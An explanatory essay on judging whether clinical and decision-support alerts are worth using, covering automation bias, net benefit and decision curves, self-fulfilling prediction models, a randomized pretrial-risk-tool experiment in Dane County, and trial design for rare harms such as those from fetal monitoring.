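Knowing about the bias may not prevent it. Many participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study said they checked the answers because they knew AI makes mistakes, yet every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that oversight rules barely address whether people can realistically meet such demands at each decision.

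Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. For example, a company could give an overseer training on automation bias and a stop button, then send them hundreds of requests a day. Planting known errors among those requests would show whether the overseer can still catch them.

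## How to judge whether an alert is worth having

A hospital or company deciding whether to switch on an alert needs to know more than whether overseers catch planted errors. It can ask four questions in order:

1. Is the alert accurate?
2. Does it change what people do?
3. Do the changed actions help?
4. Do the gains exceed all the costs, including the harm when people trust an alert that stays silent?

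An alert can do well on one question and still fail on the next. In its developers' tests, the INFANT software read traces about as well as expert obstetricians, but showing staff its severe alerts did not lead them to deliver babies any sooner. The kidney injury alert changed care, but patients fared no better. The original fetal monitor halved seizures in newborns, but whether that justified the extra surgery depends on how bad one thinks each outcome is.

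An alert is not worth having if nobody acts differently because of it, since it then cannot help patients, however accurate it is. Still, researchers can measure accuracy on stored records without involving patients, so it makes sense to start there and run an expensive trial only if the alert is accurate enough.

### Net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity leave out how bad each kind of mistake is. In 2006 Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure that includes it, called net benefit:

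net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false alerts, N the number of cases and p the action threshold. The last fraction is the harm of a needless action divided by the harm of a miss, so it converts false alerts into the same unit as correct ones. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy, so each false alert cancels a quarter of a correct one.

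The fetal program from the earlier example gave 150 correct and 2,158 false alerts in 10,000 births. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a needless operation, the threshold is 9.1% and each false alert counts for a tenth:

0.0150 − 0.2158 × 0.1 = −0.007

If a miss is 30 times as bad, the threshold is 3.2% and each false alert counts for a thirtieth:

0.0150 − 0.2158 ÷ 30 = +0.008

At the lower threshold, the program is worth as much as one that catches 78 affected babies in 10,000 births with no false alerts. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* explains that the best possible score equals the base rate, which here is 0.019, or 190 in 10,000 births. At the higher threshold, acting on the alerts does more harm than good.

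A positive score shows only that an alert beats acting on no one, which always scores 0. According to *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, an alert must also beat acting on everyone to add value. At a threshold of 3.2%, operating on every mother would score −0.014, so the program beats both policies.

People disagree about the threshold, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, which gives a decision curve. The fetal program beats both simple policies at thresholds from about 0.5% to 6.5%. *Integrating Clinical Priorities* plots its curves from 5% to 50%, for software that screens patients for opioid misuse. The fetal program would look almost useless on that chart, because it would beat both policies only between 5% and about 6.5%.

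### When staff do not follow every alert

The formula assumes that staff act on every alert and never act without one. On a real ward, they already operate on some babies without the program, ignore some of its alerts and may relax while it is silent. The program's value depends on how often they act differently because of it, and on which babies. A fuller measure adds this up over every type of case:

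value of an alert = sum of (frequency of the type × change in the chance of action × net benefit of acting)

The table applies this to the same 10,000 births, with invented figures for how often staff operate. A miss is again 10 times as bad as a needless operation, so an operation counts as +1 for a baby with acidaemia and −0.1 for a healthy one.

| Type of case | Babies | Operation rate without program | Operation rate with program | Value |
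|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acidaemia, alert | 150 | 50% | 70% | +30 |
| Acidaemia, no alert | 40 | 50% | 20% | −12 |
| Healthy, alert | 2,158 | 10% | 15% | −11 |
| Healthy, no alert | 7,652 | 10% | 8% | +15 |

The total is about +22, or +0.002 per birth, although the net benefit of the same alerts at the same threshold was −0.007. The program helps in this example because staff judge for themselves which alerts to follow. If they operated on 30% of the healthy babies with an alert instead of 15%, the total would fall to about −10.

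Staff miss 12 more affected babies because the program gives no alert, but they also spare about 150 healthy babies an operation for the same reason. Altogether, they perform 1,049 operations with the program and 1,076 without it. A study that counted only operations would find almost no difference, even though the program changed which babies were born by surgery.

Burdens that do not depend on whether staff operate, such as the price of the software and the time spent answering alerts, are also subtracted from the total. If answering an alert counts as a hundredth of a needless operation, the 2,308 alerts lower the total by another 2 points.

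### Who decides how many caesareans a seizure is worth

The same reasoning applies to the original monitor, which led to about 15 extra caesareans in the Cochrane trials for each baby spared seizures. On those two outcomes alone, the monitor is worth using only if sparing one baby seizures matters more than avoiding 15 caesareans, a threshold of 1/16, or 6.3%. In a hospital that already operates on 15% of women, the break-even point could be as high as 61 caesareans per baby.

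The ratio leaves out the extra forceps and suction births, and people disagree about how much lasting harm the seizures do.

*Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. For a decision about one labour, the mother has the strongest claim to set the exchange rate, because she undergoes the operation, faces its consequences in any later pregnancy and will usually raise the child. Dakkak and colleagues describe a woman in her third labour, with a healthy pregnancy and a normal trace, who asks to take off the monitor so that she can shower to ease the pain. For her, one of the drawbacks of monitoring is that she cannot shower. She has also given birth vaginally twice, so her chance of a caesarean is probably well below average and the 15-to-1 ratio may not apply to her.

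Any alert setting implies how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case. A hospital can't consult each mother before it chooses the setting, but it can calculate that number, publish it and let staff depart from it for a woman who weighs the risks differently.

The calculation should leave out the doctor's own risk of being sued. That risk matters to the doctor, but if it triples the weight on a miss from 10 to 30, the fetal program's net benefit rises from −0.007 to +0.008, and the program looks worthwhile even though it helps no more babies.

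### How accurate predictions can do harm

An alert can harm patients even while its predictions keep coming true, so judging it by its accuracy in use can go badly wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with late-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with good prospects. The model is accurate, because patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

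Invented numbers show how an accuracy check could miss this. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% survive six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without it. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. While the hospital treats everyone, the AUC is 0.60. After the hospital adopts the model and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, the AUC rises to 0.70, because 20 more of every 100 of those patients die.

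In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC could rise by more than 0.1 while patients did worse, even without extreme treatment effects. An alert can also look more accurate when it prompts a harmful treatment. If a kidney injury warning led staff to give too much fluid, and the patients' kidneys then got worse, the warning would appear more accurate.

Effective treatment can also make a model appear to have got worse. When doctors give effective drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, so the predictions look less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think this could change how we interpret results such as those for Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan. It is unlikely to be the main reason the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis there. If the model would have missed only 33% without staff intervening,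 staff must have prevented sepsis in about three-quarters of the patients it correctly flagged, which is hard to believe.

Another common check is calibration, which tests whether about 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not affected outcomes, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients for whom it makes no difference. Their proof covers a simple case in which doctors used to treat everyone alike, the model adds one yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays constant. Under those conditions, a loss of calibration shows that the model has changed outcomes, but not whether patients are better off.

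Harm of this kind can also prevent hospitals from collecting the evidence that would correct it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that hospitals use to choose patients for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose hospitals exclude anyone with a predicted survival below 10%, including some people who have had stem-cell transplants. Improved machines might later be able to save some of these patients, but hospitals would not find out, because they would not be giving any of them ECMO.

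### Testing whether a recommendation improves decisions

Comparing outcomes with and without an alert avoids these problems, but it does not show how many individual decisions were wrong, because nobody sees what would have happened after the opposite decision. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way around much of this problem. Their method works if chance determines which cases come with a recommendation. Suppose 75 of every 100 people arrested would commit no new offence if the judge released them without bail. The researchers don't know this number, but random assignment should make it the same with and without recommendations. Some of the 75 are released without bail, and the researchers can see that they commit no new offence. The rest have to post bail needlessly,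 but the researchers can't tell that it was needless. If the number released who commit no new offence falls from 60 to 55 when the judge sees recommendations, needless bail must have risen by five, whatever the true total is. Missed dangers are easier to count, because they are people whom the judge released and who then offended. The researchers can then add the two changes, weighting needless bail by how bad it is, to see whether the recommendations improved the judge's decisions.

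The data come from a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first of its kind. At a first hearing, the judge either releases people on their signature or requires cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new offence or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge saw in a random half of hearings.

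The 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the counts for 1,891 first arrests:

| Judge ordered cash bail | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| When the tool recommended bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| When the tool recommended release | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge agreed with the tool in 76% of cases when the recommendation was visible and 70% when it was hidden. But the overall use of bail hardly changed, as in the invented example of the fetal program, and the judge's error rate did not change significantly.

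The method also gives a range for how well the tool would have done alone, although no court let it decide. The tool would have imposed more needless bail than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, an open language model much weaker than today's best. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offence, the judge was clearly better than the tool. No weighting that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried clearly favoured the tool. Showing the recommendation only in the highest-risk cases would have lowered the judge's error rate by about one percentage point.

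These were interim data, covering about 40% of the cases in the experiment. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) had already summarised the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Decisions again moved towards the tool's recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, 45% went free on their signature when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people whose hearings included the score committed a new offence, compared with 27% of those whose hearings did not. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly.

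Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may not have been accurate enough, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect. Griffin and colleagues estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of people arrested, in which case even a perfect tool could have prevented few offences.

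The 5% figure also shows a weakness in the method. Imai and colleagues had earlier divided people into those who would offend only if released without bail, those who would offend with or without it, and those who would not offend in either case. Bail prevents an offence only in the first group. Ben-Michael and colleagues also count it as correct for the second group, because telling the groups apart requires stronger assumptions. They acknowledge this as an important limitation. A tool could therefore improve a judge's measured accuracy considerably while preventing very little crime. The same problem arises with obstetric alerts, because a caesarean helps only a baby who would come to harm without it but not with it.

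### Designing a study of an alert

The best starting point is to run the alert in every case and hide it at random in half of them, which software can do easily. This design has a weakness that critics of INFANT pointed out: people may learn from the alerts they see. In the court experiment, such learning would also break an assumption of the statistical method, so Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests.

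If staff are likely to learn from an alert, researchers should randomise whole wards or hospitals. This takes many more patients, because those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. A standard formula multiplies the size of the trial by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of patients per ward and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 1,000 patients per ward, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the trial and a correlation of 0.01 makes it 11 times as large. Adding patients from new wards gives more information than adding the same number from existing wards.

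Researchers should count every action that an alert adds, including unintended ones such as the extra fluids in the kidney alert trial, and record what people stop doing while the alert is silent. Measuring many outcomes makes chance findings more likely, so Brocklehurst and colleagues used 99% confidence intervals in INFANT for everything except the main outcomes.

Combining several outcomes into one gives a trial more cases, but it can hide effects on the outcomes that matter most. INFANT's planners expected deaths, serious brain disturbances and milder illness each to make up about a third of their combined outcome. Instead, milder illness made up 291 of the 343 cases, so the alerts could have had a substantial effect on deaths without visibly changing the total.

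An alert's effect in its first weeks may not last. Staff may respond eagerly and then tire of it, or learn which warnings they can ignore. Researchers should measure its effect again after several months. INFANT recruited women for more than three and a half years, long enough to compare early results with later ones. High staff turnover makes such a comparison harder to interpret, so it helps to follow individual staff members as well as wards.

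After a year of using an alert, a hospital could also test the effect of removing it by switching it off in a random half of its wards, with a rule for switching it back on if patients start to come to harm. If results don't get worse, the hospital may not need the alert. Worse results wouldn't necessarily mean that the alert was worth introducing, because staff may have lost skills while relying on it. Including wards that had never used the alert would help to distinguish lost skills from a real benefit of the alert.

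Testing what happens without an alert is hardest once everyone expects to have it. Dane County began giving its tool to the court in all eligible cases in January 2020, according to a county memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. Griffin and colleagues reported their final results four years later. The county could have kept measuring the tool's effect during those years by still withholding it in a random fraction of cases.

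### When the harm is too rare for a trial

The Cochrane reviewers estimated that a trial of the monitor's effect on deaths would need more than 50,000 women, but this assumes a fairly large effect. INFANT's planners wanted 46,000 women to detect a halving of an outcome they expected in 3 births per 1,000. Deaths in the trial were a tenth as common, at 0.3 per 1,000, so detecting a halving of deaths would take more than 400,000 women.

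Small studies that find no harm can't rule out rare harms. If nobody dies in 10,000 cases, the true death rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that has completed 10,000 tasks without a disaster.

A trial of 400,000 may be possible if hospitals build it into routine care. Fifty hospitals with 4,500 births a year each would reach that number in about two years if they all used the same alert, hid it at random and recorded the same outcomes. They would still have to agree on how to obtain consent, and some women would decline.

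The usual alternative is to study a more common outcome as a substitute for the rare one. INFANT, for example, was large enough to detect a 28% fall in severe acidaemia. But a substitute is only useful if improving it also improves the rare outcome, and that doesn't always happen. In the trials, the monitor reduced seizures but did not reduce cerebral palsy.

Planting dangerous cases, as Anthropic did with permission requests, lets researchers test alerts for AI systems without waiting for a rare event. But these tests cannot measure how often the event occurs or how much damage it would do.

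If none of this is possible, whoever has to decide can still work out how large the unproven benefit would have to be to justify the alert. In the Cochrane trials, monitoring led to one extra caesarean for every 44 women. If a baby's death is as bad as 1,000 caesareans, preventing one death in 44,000 births would be enough to justify the extra caesareans. The trials' confidence interval for deaths is far too wide to rule out a benefit or a harm of that size.

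The monitor can prevent less harm when a woman is at low risk, so listening at intervals is a reasonable default if the ward has enough staff to do it properly. The case for using the monitor is stronger when a woman is at high risk because the possible benefit is larger, though still unproven. A hospital that adopts such a policy should tell women how weak the evidence on deaths is and set a date to review the policy.
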